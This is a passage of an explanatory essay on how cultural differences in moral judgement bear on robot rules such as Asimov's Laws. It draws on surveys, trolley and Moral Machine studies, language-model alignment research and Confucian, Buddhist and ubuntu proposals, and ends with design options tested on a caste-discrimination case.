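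- Autonomy: if she doesn't know, she can't choose her treatment, settle her affairs or say goodbye. Silence harms her even if she remains cheerful.
- Community: her son may think it is his duty to carry the news for her. If a machine tells her first, it makes him fail in that duty and leaves her alone with the shock.
- Divinity: a Catholic may want to know so that she can prepare her soul. But Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes reported in 1995 that many Navajo people they interviewed believed that speaking of a bad outcome could bring it about.

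This dispute is partly about facts, as Turiel would expect. The son may say that the news will destroy her hope and shorten her life, and doctors can test this by comparing patients who were told with patients who were not. But they can't test every belief about the effects of words, and even perfect evidence about her health would not determine how to weigh a few calmer weeks against the chance to say goodbye. As Gray would predict, the son and a doctor who favours telling her could each sincerely accuse the other of harming her.

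The difficulty remains in a hospital. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* reports that people within one culture treated the duty not to harm as clearly moral in business but less clearly so in medicine. It suggests this is because doctors may justifiably injure patients, for example by operating on them. One could defend telling Mrs Park the news in the same way, but surgeons normally have their patients' consent, and nobody has asked her whether she wants to hear it.

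A robot that guessed from a patient's background whether she would want to be told would often be wrong. In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a survey of 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, with 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether a patient should be told of a cancer that had spread. Among European Americans, 87 per cent said yes, compared with 88 per cent of African Americans, 65 per cent of Mexican Americans and 47 per cent of Korean Americans. A robot that followed the majority in each group would tell patients in the first three groups but not Korean Americans, even though nearly half of the Korean Americans surveyed thought the patient should be told. Attitudes may have changed since then.

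It is better to ask her, and to ask before the scan, because asking afterwards would give away that the news was bad. The robot or a nurse could say, "If we find something serious, would you like to hear it yourself, or should we speak to your son first?" Staff should ask her in private, because with her son in the room she might give the answer he wanted. They should also tell her she can change her mind.

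This question lets the woman hand the decision to her son, so she can still get what she wants if she puts her family first. If the staff follow the family's custom without asking, a woman who wants to know has no chance to say so. The question arguably still favours autonomy, since it makes the choice hers. It also has a real drawback, because in some families simply asking her would seem cruel when the family is there to spare her such decisions.

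If nobody asked in time, the robot still shouldn't tell her that the scan was clear. She might make plans for a year she won't live to see, and she would have little reason to believe anything else it told her. It could truthfully say that the doctor has the results and ask whether she wants to hear them herself or have the doctor tell her son instead. The question may frighten her, but a doctor can come and answer her questions.

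## How societies differ on standing by, choosing victims and obeying

Even if everyone in Mrs Park's hospital agreed about what would harm her, they could still disagree about whether the robot must prevent it, whether to excuse the robot if it hurt her by mistake, and whether her son's instructions count for more than a nurse's. Societies answer such questions differently, whereas Asimov's laws settle them the same way everywhere.

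### Calling out and keeping quiet

The First Law ranks doing harm and allowing it equally, but most people psychologists have tested judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Psychologists call this omission bias, although philosophers who defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm would not call it a bias.

In 2010 Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported an exception among Maya farmers in rural Mexico. They presented dilemmas in Tseltal, the local language, and asked people to rate a bystander's conduct on a five-point scale. In one story, a truck is speeding towards five pedestrians, and the bystander saves them by calling another man into its path. In a second version, the man is already about to step into the road and the bystander keeps quiet. The farmers did not rate calling the man as worse than keeping quiet, but a more educated and less rural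 Maya group did. The farmers understood the stories and saw that calling him did more to cause his death. According to The Psychologist, the farmers had no specific law against standing by, and Abarbanell and Hauser suspected that the close ties and obligations of village life explained the result.

Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, repeated the comparison in an indigenous village of about 350 people in Nicaragua, where households regularly work together on projects. They tested 120 adults and added a version with stampeding cattle, which were more familiar to the villagers than runaway vehicles. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

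| Danger to the five | Bystander keeps quiet | Bystander calls the man over |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3.51 | 3.58 |
| Stampede | 3.53 | 3.68 |

Neither difference is statistically reliable, and both are in the opposite direction from omission bias. With about 60 people rating each story, the study could have missed a small bias but would probably have detected a medium-sized one.

The Maya farmers rated the two kinds of conduct as equally bad, whereas the Nicaraguan villagers rated them as equally good. Someone who sees no difference between killing and letting die may conclude that keeping quiet is as bad as killing, which supports a strict inaction clause. Or they may conclude that killing is as acceptable as keeping quiet, which would allow a robot to lure a man under a truck to save five others.

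In both studies, the bystander kept quiet to save five people. Neither study tested what people think of someone who lets a man drown because helping is too much trouble. The results are therefore more relevant to whether allowing harm is as bad as doing it, as the First Law implies, than to whether there is a duty to rescue at all.

### When the law requires a rescue

In France, a person who deliberately fails to help someone in danger, when he could have done so without risk to himself or others, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. In Germany, the maximum is one year in prison. In 2017 a court in Essen fined three people who had walked past an elderly man lying unconscious in the lobby of a bank. They said they had taken him for a sleeping homeless man.

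England and most American states, which have common-law systems, impose no general duty to help a stranger in danger. In these places, a stranger who watches a toddler drown in a shallow pond usually commits no crime. Parents and lifeguards do have a duty to act, as does anyone who created the danger. Vermont is an exception, but its fine for failing to help is at most $100.

These laws are poor evidence of what people think is right. Hardly anyone in London believes the stranger by the pond behaved acceptably. Defenders of the common-law rule usually argue that the state should not force people to help one another, or that courts could not fairly choose which onlookers in a crowd to prosecute. People can accept these arguments and still think rescue is a moral duty. The arguments are also weaker for a robot, which has no liberty to lose if its makers require it to help.

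Even the French and German duties are far narrower than Asimov's. They apply to emergencies, not to minor hazards such as a frayed wire, and neither requires anyone to take a serious risk. German law also excuses people who could help only by neglecting another important duty, which might apply to the robot carrying heart pills to an old man. A maker could build a duty like Germany's into every robot it sells. The robot would then do more in London than English law requires of a passer-by, but few Londoners would object.

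### Accidents and mistakes

The detective Elijah Baley thought an accurate First Law would forbid only what a robot *knows* will harm someone. This assumes that ignorance is a good excuse, which some societies accept much less readily than others.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Each person heard four stories, drawn from cases in which a man hits somebody, poisons a village well, takes another person's bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive. In others he acted by accident, for example because he mistook the bag for his own, or he had a reason not to do it. People then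 rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and how it would affect his reputation.

When an act was intentional, the odds of a verdict one step harsher were about 5 times as high overall. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for the poisoned well and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intention had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Its overall effect was too small to detect among the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. In those two societies and among the Hadza of Tanzania, it made little or no difference even to judgements of theft or poisoning.

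Each person also judged three stories about a man who hits someone for a reason. In every society, people were much more lenient if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. If he wrongly believed he was breaking up a fight, people in Los Angeles largely excused him, but people on Yasawa did not. No society excused a man for hitting a weak person in the belief that toughening the person up was praiseworthy.

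The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that a richer account of each society would have cast serious doubt on whether the cases behind such ratings were numerically comparable. He notes that Yasawans often regard wrongs against more distant outsiders as more permissible. If so, a story about a stranger's bag may suggest a different offence to Yasawans than to people in Los Angeles.

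Five years later, one of the original researchers warned against dividing societies into those that care about intentions and those that don't. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that the weight people give to intention also varies by offence within a society. Many Yasawans think it improper to speculate about other people's thoughts, but when experimenters prompted some of them to think about thoughts before judging, they condemned failed attempts more harshly than accidents, so they could evidently consider intention even if they did not usually do so.

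Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. But they readily distinguish accidents from deliberate wrongs in other cases, as Astuti and Bloch (2015) show in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident apologises and replaces it, while someone who breaks it on purpose may have to face a village assembly.

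The broken bucket suggests how a robot's rules could accommodate the disagreement. A robot can't avoid a danger it has no way of detecting, so its rules have to refer to what it knows or could find out. This is true both on Yasawa and in Los Angeles. But people could disagree about how carefully the robot should have read the label before it tipped a powder into the well, and about what its owner owes the village afterwards.

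Many societies separate compensation from blame. Barrett and Saxe describe a search of anthropologists' records in which 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some form of strict liability, usually for killings. Strict liability makes people answer for harm they cause even if they neither intended nor foresaw it. Western countries apply it too, for instance to the makers of defective products. So Baley's condition can stay in the robot's instructions everywhere, as long as nobody uses it as an excuse not to pay for the damage.

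### Whom should a car spare?

The First Law does not specify whom a robot should save when it cannot save everyone. On the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visitors chose which of two groups a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing one of them. The groups differed in nine ways, including number, age, sex, social status, and whether they were people or pets. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results from about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories.

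Overall, visitors preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included Latin America and France. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also favoured people over pets less strongly than the others did.

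Anyone with internet access could take part, but most participants were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Their choices may differ from those of other people in their countries.

Even a representative survey would not show that a car should act on these preferences, however widely people share them. The First Law protects "a human being" without mentioning age or rank. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government likewise said that cars in unavoidable accidents must not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features. A car that followed local preferences would value a pensioner's life less after crossing from Germany into France. It would also have to favour executives over homeless people in many countries.

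### One life for five

The same website offered three older dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers:

- Switch: a man can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker.
- Loop: the second track leads back to the five, but the body of the one worker on it will stop the trolley.
- Footbridge: the man can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

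Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people. On average across the countries, 81 per cent would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country, but the percentages varied. People in China and Japan were among the least willing to sacrifice anyone. This sample was also self-selected, and about a third were young, college-educated men.

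The shared order counts against the First Law's treatment of these cases. Each case is a choice between one death and five, so a robot that only counted deaths would treat them the same. People in all 42 countries judged them differently, and a robot that pushed someone off a bridge would shock many who approved of using the switch.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) examined one possible reason in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, which covers 45 countries. In Western, Eastern and Southern countries, people found sacrificing one person to save others less acceptable if the person doing it had to use his own physical force. In Western countries, physical force mattered more when he intended the victim's death as a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive elsewhere.

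The finding about force may be a poor guide for robots even if it is universal. A robot's arm is a machine, like a railway switch, and the man on the bridge would die whether the robot pushed him or opened a trapdoor under him. The victim's role seems a better reason for restraint, because people can reasonably object to being used to stop a trolley whether or not the robot touches them.

Researchers are less sure why the levels differ. Awad and colleagues found that people accepted sacrifice more in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones (the correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge). They suggest that people who depend on the same friends for life avoid endorsing such sacrifices because, as earlier research found, people distrust those who do. This is plausible, but Asian countries account for most of the pattern,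 and a correlation between countries cannot show why any particular person judged as they did. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between these levels and how individualist or collectivist a country was.

A smaller comparison of English and Chinese participants also points to social pressure. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked people how likely they were to act and how many people out of 100 they thought would find it acceptable. Both groups were more willing to use a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less likely to use the switch. Both groups also rated their own likelihood of acting below the level of approval they expected from others, with a wider gap among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey conclude that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what others would think. The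 wider gap could instead mean that they had some other reason for holding back, since their willingness to act fell short of the approval they expected.

People's choices can also depend on the local consequences they expect. Winking and Koster report that the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, rarely agree to sacrifice one man for five, partly because they fear that his relatives would take revenge. Their reluctance could reflect a calculation that killing one man will lead to more deaths, rather than respect for a moral constraint. The Nicaraguan villagers were unusually willing to make the sacrifice. In one of Winking and Koster's studies, 94 per cent said they would shut a gate to divert stampeding cattle from five men towards one, and 62 per cent said they would push a man into a gap to stop the herd. Some mentioned the children that five dead men would leave behind. The two communities may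 have been predicting different consequences, which a robot designer could not learn from the percentages alone.

### Rare dilemmas and ordinary risks

One objection to this research is that robots will almost never face such choices. A delivery robot mostly has to avoid feet and kerbs. A real car that is about to crash can seldom predict exactly who will die, let alone identify which pedestrian is a doctor, and it can usually brake. People's answers about trolleys also don't help us decide how loudly a care robot should speak or how often it should check on a patient.

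The objection is right about most of a robot's work, but ordinary driving also divides risk between people. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic. The shift in risk on any one trip is tiny, but over millions of trips it may determine whether more cyclists or more drivers die. Somebody has to choose how much room the car leaves, so opinions about whose safety matters more are relevant.

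It is still doubtful that trolley problems measure those opinions well. Jiang and Harvey found that answers hardly changed when the trolley would cause only injuries with no lasting effects, so the results may not depend on the threat of death. But their participants knew exactly who would get hurt, and people may judge a small risk spread over thousands of strangers differently. It would be more useful to ask people in several countries how much room a car should leave a cyclist and how much delay they would accept to make the road safer.

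### Do language models share these preferences?

Robots increasingly use language models to plan what they do, so it matters whose preferences these models reproduce. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of such models. He measured how strongly each of the nine factors affected a model's choices and compared the results with those of the human visitors. With *m* for the model's figure on a factor and *h* for the human one, the distance between them is:

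D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

If a model matched the visitors on every factor, D would be 0. Larger models generally came closer, and the distance fell roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where *S* is the model's size. A model ten times as large would be about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to use estimates where makers do not publish their models' sizes.

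Takemoto compared the models with an average of people from all countries, which hides the differences between the clusters. Suppose the preference for sparing the young were 0.3 in one country and 0.7 in another. A model with a preference of 0.5 would match their average but neither country. So his results can't show whether models reproduce cultural differences.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024). They translated Moral Machine dilemmas into more than 100 languages, put them to 19 models, and compared the answers with the preferences of people in the countries where each language is spoken. The models matched those people significantly better in some languages than in others. A family's robot might therefore weigh lives differently if someone spoke to it in Hindi rather than English. Language is also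 only a rough guide to culture, because a Spanish speaker could live in Madrid or Lima.

A model that closely matched the visitors' preferences would not necessarily be safe to follow, since the visitors tend to favour people of high status. Such tests are more useful for showing a model's makers which preferences it has acquired without anyone choosing them.

### Whose orders, and how much obedience

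Unlike most societies, the Second Law gives everyone's orders equal force. Soldiers obey officers almost everywhere, but societies differ in how much people defer to their elders in the family or to senior colleagues at work. Confucian role ethics, for example, ties what people owe one another to their roles in the family and the state.

The American psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in the next room increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. In one standard version, 26 out of 40 continued to the highest level. Thomas Blass later compared repetitions in several countries, and reported in 2012 that an average of about 61 per cent obeyed fully in the American studies and about 66 per cent in the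 others. This kind of obedience is clearly not limited to one culture, but the procedures differed too much to rank the countries.

A robot under the First Law would have refused to give the first painful shock. Milgram's volunteers show that many people under pressure put obedience above avoiding harm, but this doesn't mean they think obedience should come first. Many of the volunteers protested and sweated as they carried on. Their behaviour is a reason to rank the First Law above the Second, because a robot would face the same pressure to obey, and its owner might not resist it either.

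The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede compared IBM staff in dozens of countries around 1970. He asked, among other things, how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. He used the answers to build an index of "power distance", or how far people with less power expect and accept inequality. Scores ran from 11 for Austria to 104 for Malaysia. Comparing employees of one company removed some differences between jobs, but IBM's staff did not represent their countries. Employees may also be afraid to contradict a manager without believing that they ought to obey, and the surveys are more than fifty years old.

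*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* examined moral judgement more directly, in five small-scale societies and two large ones. As its researchers expected, adults broadly condemned a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities considered it acceptable. If a village leader's approval makes an act seem less wrong, his order to a robot may also change what his neighbours think the robot is permitted to do. Under Asimov's laws, an order to injure someone is void whoever gives it. This is a useful safeguard, because a leader could otherwise make a beating permissible just by approving of it.

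The evidence on elders is less helpful because much of it concerns what grown children owe their parents, such as visits, money or care, and a robot has no parents. It does not settle what a robot should do if a grandfather tells it to turn the heating off but his granddaughter, who bought the robot, tells it to leave the heating on. A family that defers to age might expect the robot to obey him, while another might say the owner decides.

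There is even less evidence about robots that refuse orders. Most of the 54 people whom Kuzmenko and Shvai asked about such robots lived in Ukraine, so their answers can't show how countries differ. In 2021, Takanori Komatsu, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz compared Americans and Japanese and reported parallel patterns of blame for robots in moral dilemmas. But blaming a robot for its choice in a dilemma is different from judging its refusal to obey. Researchers seem not to have shown people in many countries the same robot refusing the same order, first from an old man and then from a child. Until they do, claims that one nation wants obedient robots and another wants independent ones are mostly guesswork.

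A maker can avoid the worst mistakes without waiting for that study. It could let each household decide whose ordinary orders take priority, so that the family with the grandfather can put him first. This ranking should not apply to orders to hurt someone, and a child who shouts "stop" should be able to stop the robot even if her grandfather has told it to carry on.

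## Robot rules from other moral traditions

A family that puts the grandfather's orders first adds its own rule to Asimov's. Some writers have based whole sets of robot rules on moral traditions other than his.

### A robot that keeps to its role

The philosopher JeeLoo Liu (2023), in *Confucian robotic ethics*, offers one of the most detailed alternatives. She draws on the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius (551–479 BC) and his pupils, and arrives at seven principles. Slightly shortened, they require a robot to:

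1. fulfil its assigned role, first and foremost;
2. not impose on people what they least want, when it has other options;
3. speak and act in a trustworthy way;
4. assess each situation flexibly and choose the most appropriate response;
5. be humble in manner and speech;
6. respect its task and the person it is talking to;
7. help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this would break the first two principles, and refuse to help with projects that would bring out their evil qualities or produce immorality.

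The first principle comes from the virtue of loyalty, which Liu interprets as loyalty to one's role and its moral duties, not to a superior. Confucius wanted ministers to serve their ruler by offering counsel, not by obeying blindly, and he taught people not to meddle in the affairs of a post they do not hold. A care robot should therefore look after its patient, but should not help her to die or judge whether her life is worth keeping. Liu puts this principle first because she thinks a machine that may become very powerful should have a limited job.

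The second principle comes from Confucius's rule "Do not impose on others what you would not wish for yourself." Liu prefers this to the positive version, treating others as we would like to be treated, because people agree more about what they don't want than about what they do. A robot has no wishes of its own, so she would give it a scale of human preferences. Societies that disagree about harm would presumably fill in the scale differently.

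Liu considers this principle more flexible than the First Law's ban on injuring people, because the scale could rank radical injustice as worse than physical harm. She accepts that a robot with a suitable role might then join an uprising against injustice. Many people would find this alarming, since both sides in a civil war usually think the other is unjust. Asimov's ban at least keeps robots from fighting for either side.

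Her principles have no inaction clause. A robot must prevent harm only if its role requires it, so a robot lifeguard must watch the water, but a robot cleaner need not look for frayed wires in other people's flats. The principles also contain no general duty to obey. A household robot could refuse to carry the silver to a burglar's van because that is not part of its job and the seventh principle forbids it to assist with wrongdoing. Under the same principle, it should help people improve only when they ask, so it would not lecture its owner about his temper.

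Liu compares the two sets of rules using the runaway trolley heading for five people. She argues that the First Law forbids the robot to pull the lever, because that would injure one person, and also forbids it to do nothing, because that would let the five come to harm. A robot that worked out the lesser harm, like those in *The Robots of Dawn*, would pull it. Under her principles, the answer depends on the robot's job. A robot that drives the trolley or works for the railway should pull the lever, because its duty is to cause the least harm it can. A robot that is just passing has no such duty, and the second principle makes it prefer inaction, so it should leave the lever alone. No robot may push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

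Liu sensibly asks what the robot's job is. We expect railway staff to deal with runaway trolleys, and we would not want every passing delivery robot to switch the points. But her verdicts do not quite follow from her ranking. If the role comes first, and the railway robot's role is to keep deaths to a minimum, it should also push the man off the bridge. To avoid this, she has to say that the role includes pulling levers but not pushing people. That is plausible, but we know it only because we already have a view about what railway staff may do to people.

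Wicked roles cause the same difficulty. A dictator might make a robot the guard of a prison full of journalists. Liu can reply that a social role is also a moral assignment, so no role can require cruelty. This is a good reply, but somebody must then judge which roles are legitimate before the first principle can guide a robot.

The principles also give too little guidance on emergencies. A robot fetching milk has no role that requires it to save a drowning child, and stopping would delay the milk. The fourth principle might still require it to stop, because a rescue is obviously the appropriate response, but the robot's role comes "first and foremost". Mencius, the most influential early follower of Confucius, thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. Liu thinks robots can't have such feelings. If that's right, they need an explicit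 duty to help in an emergency, like the one in German law.

Liu leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents, although it is central to Confucian ethics. A robot has no parents, and she fears that exclusive devotion to its designers could be very dangerous. Leaving it out seems wise, but it shows how much she had to choose for herself. Another Confucian might have kept obedience to elders, and most people in China or Korea have never voted on either version. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, Liu later asked people what robots should do when virtues conflict, such as loyalty with humaneness or obedience with righteousness. Her questions included whether a robot may lie, whom it should rescue first and whether it should obey immoral orders.

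### Suffering and relationships

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom proposes a Buddhist ideal that he calls "machine enlightenment". An enlightened machine would realise that all things depend on one another and would be committed to relieving all beings of suffering. He intends this as a standard for judging ethical guidelines, so designers could use it even if no machine ever reached it. The standard also applies to the designers themselves. On the podcast The Good Robot, he suggested that technologists go against Buddhist ethics if they isolate themselves and use technology only to enrich themselves.

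This ideal protects animals, which the First Law does not, so a robot that followed it would not drown the kittens. Orders would have no authority of their own and would matter only if carrying them out relieved suffering. But a commitment to relieve the suffering of all beings is even broader than the inaction clause. If designers made it a command, a robot could spend all its time rescuing animals as small as beetles.

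African philosophers have discussed a different ideal called *ubuntu*, often citing the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, holds that acts are right if they honour relationships in which people share a way of life and care about one another. In a 2021 essay, he argued from African values that AI systems should not simply produce the greatest total good, partly because people owe more to their own families. On this view, a household robot with one dose of medicine might be right to give it to its owner's mother instead of an equally sick stranger, whereas the First Law treats the two alike and gives no guidance.

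In 2022, Cindy Friedman used *ubuntu* to criticise humanoid robots that take the place of human company. If we become good people by dealing with other people, a machine that is always available and never needs anything could slow our moral development. A companion robot could do this without injuring anyone or disobeying an order, so the Three Laws would not forbid it. A robot built on Friedman's view might remind a lonely man to ring his sister instead of offering to play cards with him again.

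A defender of individual rights will worry about people who want to leave a relationship. A robot whose main aim was to keep a family together might tell a frightened wife to go home. Metz could answer that relationships deserve respect only when the people in them care about each other's good, and her husband plainly does not care about hers. But the robot would then have to judge the marriage, and it may have only the husband's account.

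### Astro Boy and the Korean charter

In Japan, the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka gave robots a longer list of laws in *Astro Boy*, a comic he began in 1952 about a powerful robot boy. As English-speaking writers usually report the list, robots must serve people and never injure or kill them. They must call their maker "father" and may not go abroad without permission, make money, or rebuild a robot that people have taken apart.

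Tezuka's requirements that robots serve people and not injure them correspond roughly to Asimov's first two laws, though Tezuka's list has no inaction clause. Most of his other laws restrict robots much as passports and guild rules have restricted people. Tezuka's laws are also laws of a state, so a robot can break them and be punished, while Asimov's robots cannot knowingly break theirs. Tezuka often showed robots being treated unfairly, so it would be a mistake to read his list as a recommendation. The list is no better evidence of what Japanese people want from robots than Asimov's stories are of what Americans want.

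In 2007, South Korea had a team of 12 scientists, doctors, psychologists and robot developers drafting a Robot Ethics Charter for release by the end of the year, according to Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*. Their leader, Kim Dae-Won, said they were deciding how far robot technology could go and how people would live with robots. Harper's *South Korea was working on a code of robot ethics* claimed the code was based on the Three Laws. But TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* presented the laws only as background, so it is unclear from these reports how much the drafters took from Asimov. In Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code* (2007), a member of a university robot club complained that the rules would restrict robot development before anyone had made advanced robots.

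The charter does not seem to have come into force as promised. In 2011 Korean security specialists were still calling for the country to adopt one. A decree of May 2024 still has articles on the charter's content and on a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee, along with articles on financing the industry and recommending that people buy robots (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024). The charter therefore survives as a provision in legislation that largely promotes robots, not as a First Law that every Korean robot must obey. The Goethe-Institut reports that the National Assembly adopted a general AI law in December 2024, set to take effect on 22 January 2026.

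### Countries do not have one mind

The psychologist Emily Cross doubts that research supports strict divisions between cultures in how people see robots. In *Culture shock in the robot age*, she quotes the writer Thomas Ramge, who called robots "enemies in Europe, servants in America, colleagues in China, and friends in Japan". Her doubt is also a reason not to assume that Confucian rules suit China and Astro Boy's suit Japan. With Velvetina Lim and Maki Rooksby, Cross reviewed 50 studies of how culture affects people's dealings with robots. Participants from Asia, mainly Japan and South Korea, were often more open to robots in social roles, such as helping with childcare, and more realistic about what robots could do.

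But most of the studies used participants from Japan or the United States, and very few included anyone from Africa or Latin America. Cross also notes that people in Japan see many more robots in public places, and that the Japanese and Korean governments support the technology. Americans might become just as relaxed about robots if they saw them in every shopping centre. Cross adds that even Italians and Britons have differed markedly in how they would use a robot at work.

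Selma Šabanović and her colleagues have criticised the familiar contrast between Japanese who love robots and Americans who fear them. They object that it treats each culture as fixed, although engineers, companies and officials help shape what people think of robots, partly by repeating that the Japanese love them. In 2007 Bartneck and three colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries. Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, a robot dog, so they did not represent their countries.

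For *General Republics’ Opinions on Robot Ethics*, Nomura asked 100 people in each of four countries three open-ended questions in early 2013. The table shows how many gave each kind of answer.

| Out of 100 people | Japan | USA | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought of films, comics or other fiction on hearing "robots" and "ethics" | 21 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Named unemployment as a problem | 13 | 23 | 18 | 36 |
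| Named crime or war as a problem | 15 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Proposed restricting robots | 52 | 43 | 43 | 30 |

Despite Japan's reputation for loving robots, Japanese participants were the most likely to propose restrictions, though 48 of them did not. The gap of nine between Japan and the United States could easily be due to chance in samples this small. Germans and Americans proposed restrictions equally often and the French less often, so a single "European" setting would have suited one of the two European countries poorly. Nomura warns that his samples are too small to support general conclusions, and all of his participants had registered with an online survey company.

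A robot that relied on national averages would often misjudge people. *Why robots can be culturally insensitive*, in The Conversation, gives the example of a robot that chats to a man about the war because he is British. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Smith and Mansouri object that treating culture as nationality ignores subcultures, hides finer differences, and excludes refugees and stateless people. They think culture emerges as people interact, so nobody can explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot. That may go too far, since a designer can surely program a robot to remove its muddy wheel covers at the door. But their objection is a good reason not to limit a robot's cultural settings to a list of countries.

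### Does disagreement refute a universal First Law?

Better surveys would probably still find that people disagree about harm, but disagreement alone does not prove cultural relativism, the view that what is right depends on a society's standards. If that view were true, no First Law could be right everywhere. People once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and it doesn't follow that the slave owners were right. Many disagreements also come from different beliefs about facts, such as how eating fish affects a widow.

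Relativists have a better argument from moral disagreements that remain when people agree on the facts, such as those Haidt and colleagues found over the woman who cleaned with her old flag. Relativism explains these disagreements easily, because it implies that there is no further truth to find. Anyone who rejects relativism has to say either that one side is mistaken or that the question has no single answer, although other moral questions do.

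Anderson replies that if both sides in a moral dispute are correct, we cannot criticise what other people do, however terrible, or say that the United States became more ethical when it extended rights to black people and women. She thinks most ethicists believe moral questions have correct answers in principle, even if nobody has found them all, whereas the choice of a shirt is only a matter of taste.

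A relativist could answer the first charge by saying that she condemns slave owners by the standards of her own society. The charge about progress is harder to answer. If a society's standards decide what is right there, an abolitionist in a slave society is mistaken until enough people agree with her. The relativist might reply that the abolitionist is appealing to deeper values that her society already holds, such as equality. That would help an American abolitionist who could quote the Declaration of Independence, but not one in a society that had never praised equality. These problems give us a strong reason not to build a robot that decides what is right solely by local approval, though they don't prove that relativism is false, since a true theory can have unwelcome consequences.

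Relativism would also give a robot's maker little guidance. Suppose a Dutch company sells a robot made in Osaka to a Nigerian family in Texas. It would be unclear which society's standards the robot should follow, and the family itself may belong to several societies. Relativism does not imply that robots should follow local customs. If people in the Netherlands think it wrong to sell a machine that will beat somebody on request, then under relativism the Dutch company acts wrongly when it sells one abroad.

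Disagreement therefore complicates some parts of a universal First Law more than others, but it does not refute the law. People nearly everywhere condemn hitting someone for no reason, so the ban on injuring can apply fairly well across cultures, but a broad definition of harm applies poorly, as does a duty to prevent every harm it covers. Anderson sensibly advises designers to allow for grey areas and expect to revise their theory.

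### Three designs and a tea stall

Designers could handle the disagreement in at least three ways. They could give every robot a small set of rules that almost all societies share, let each place adjust its robots to local norms, or have the people affected agree on the rules. Each approach faces a hard test when a local norm harms a minority.

Some tea stalls in India have kept separate cups for Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest. Indian law forbids this discrimination and many Indians have campaigned against it, so the practice does not represent Indian culture as a whole. Suppose a village stall buys a robot, and most of the customers want it to keep the cups separate. A Dalit man who stops there every morning gets the same tea as everyone else and suffers no physical harm, but being served in a separate cup humiliates him in front of his neighbours.

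A thin shared core would protect him from a beating, even one the whole village approved of, but not from the separate cup, because the rules that almost everybody accepts cover little beyond killing, injury and theft. The designers could add a rule against treating people as inferior by birth, but most of the customers would reject it, so the core would no longer be something everyone agreed on.

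A defender of the core can accept this. Anderson thinks slavery is wrong whatever a society believes, and a rule can be justified to people who don't yet accept it. But designers should then admit that they are relying on an argument about equality rather than a survey. They might get the argument wrong, so they have reason to keep such additions few and to publish their reasoning.

Local settings do worst in this case if the majority controls them. The stall owner would choose the village's setting, and the robot would enforce the custom more reliably than a tired waiter who sometimes mixes up the cups. A robot that learned manners by watching the customers would also enforce the custom, even if nobody chose that setting.

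The design works much better if each person can adjust only how the robot treats them. A widow who believes she should not eat fish can tell the robot never to serve it to her, but her neighbours cannot make it refuse fish to every widow. At the stall, a customer who dislikes sharing cups may bring his own, but he may not decide which cup the Dalit man gets. This rule separates a person's own way of life from their wish to control other people's. It will not settle everything, because some customs, such as keeping quiet at a funeral, work only if everybody follows them.

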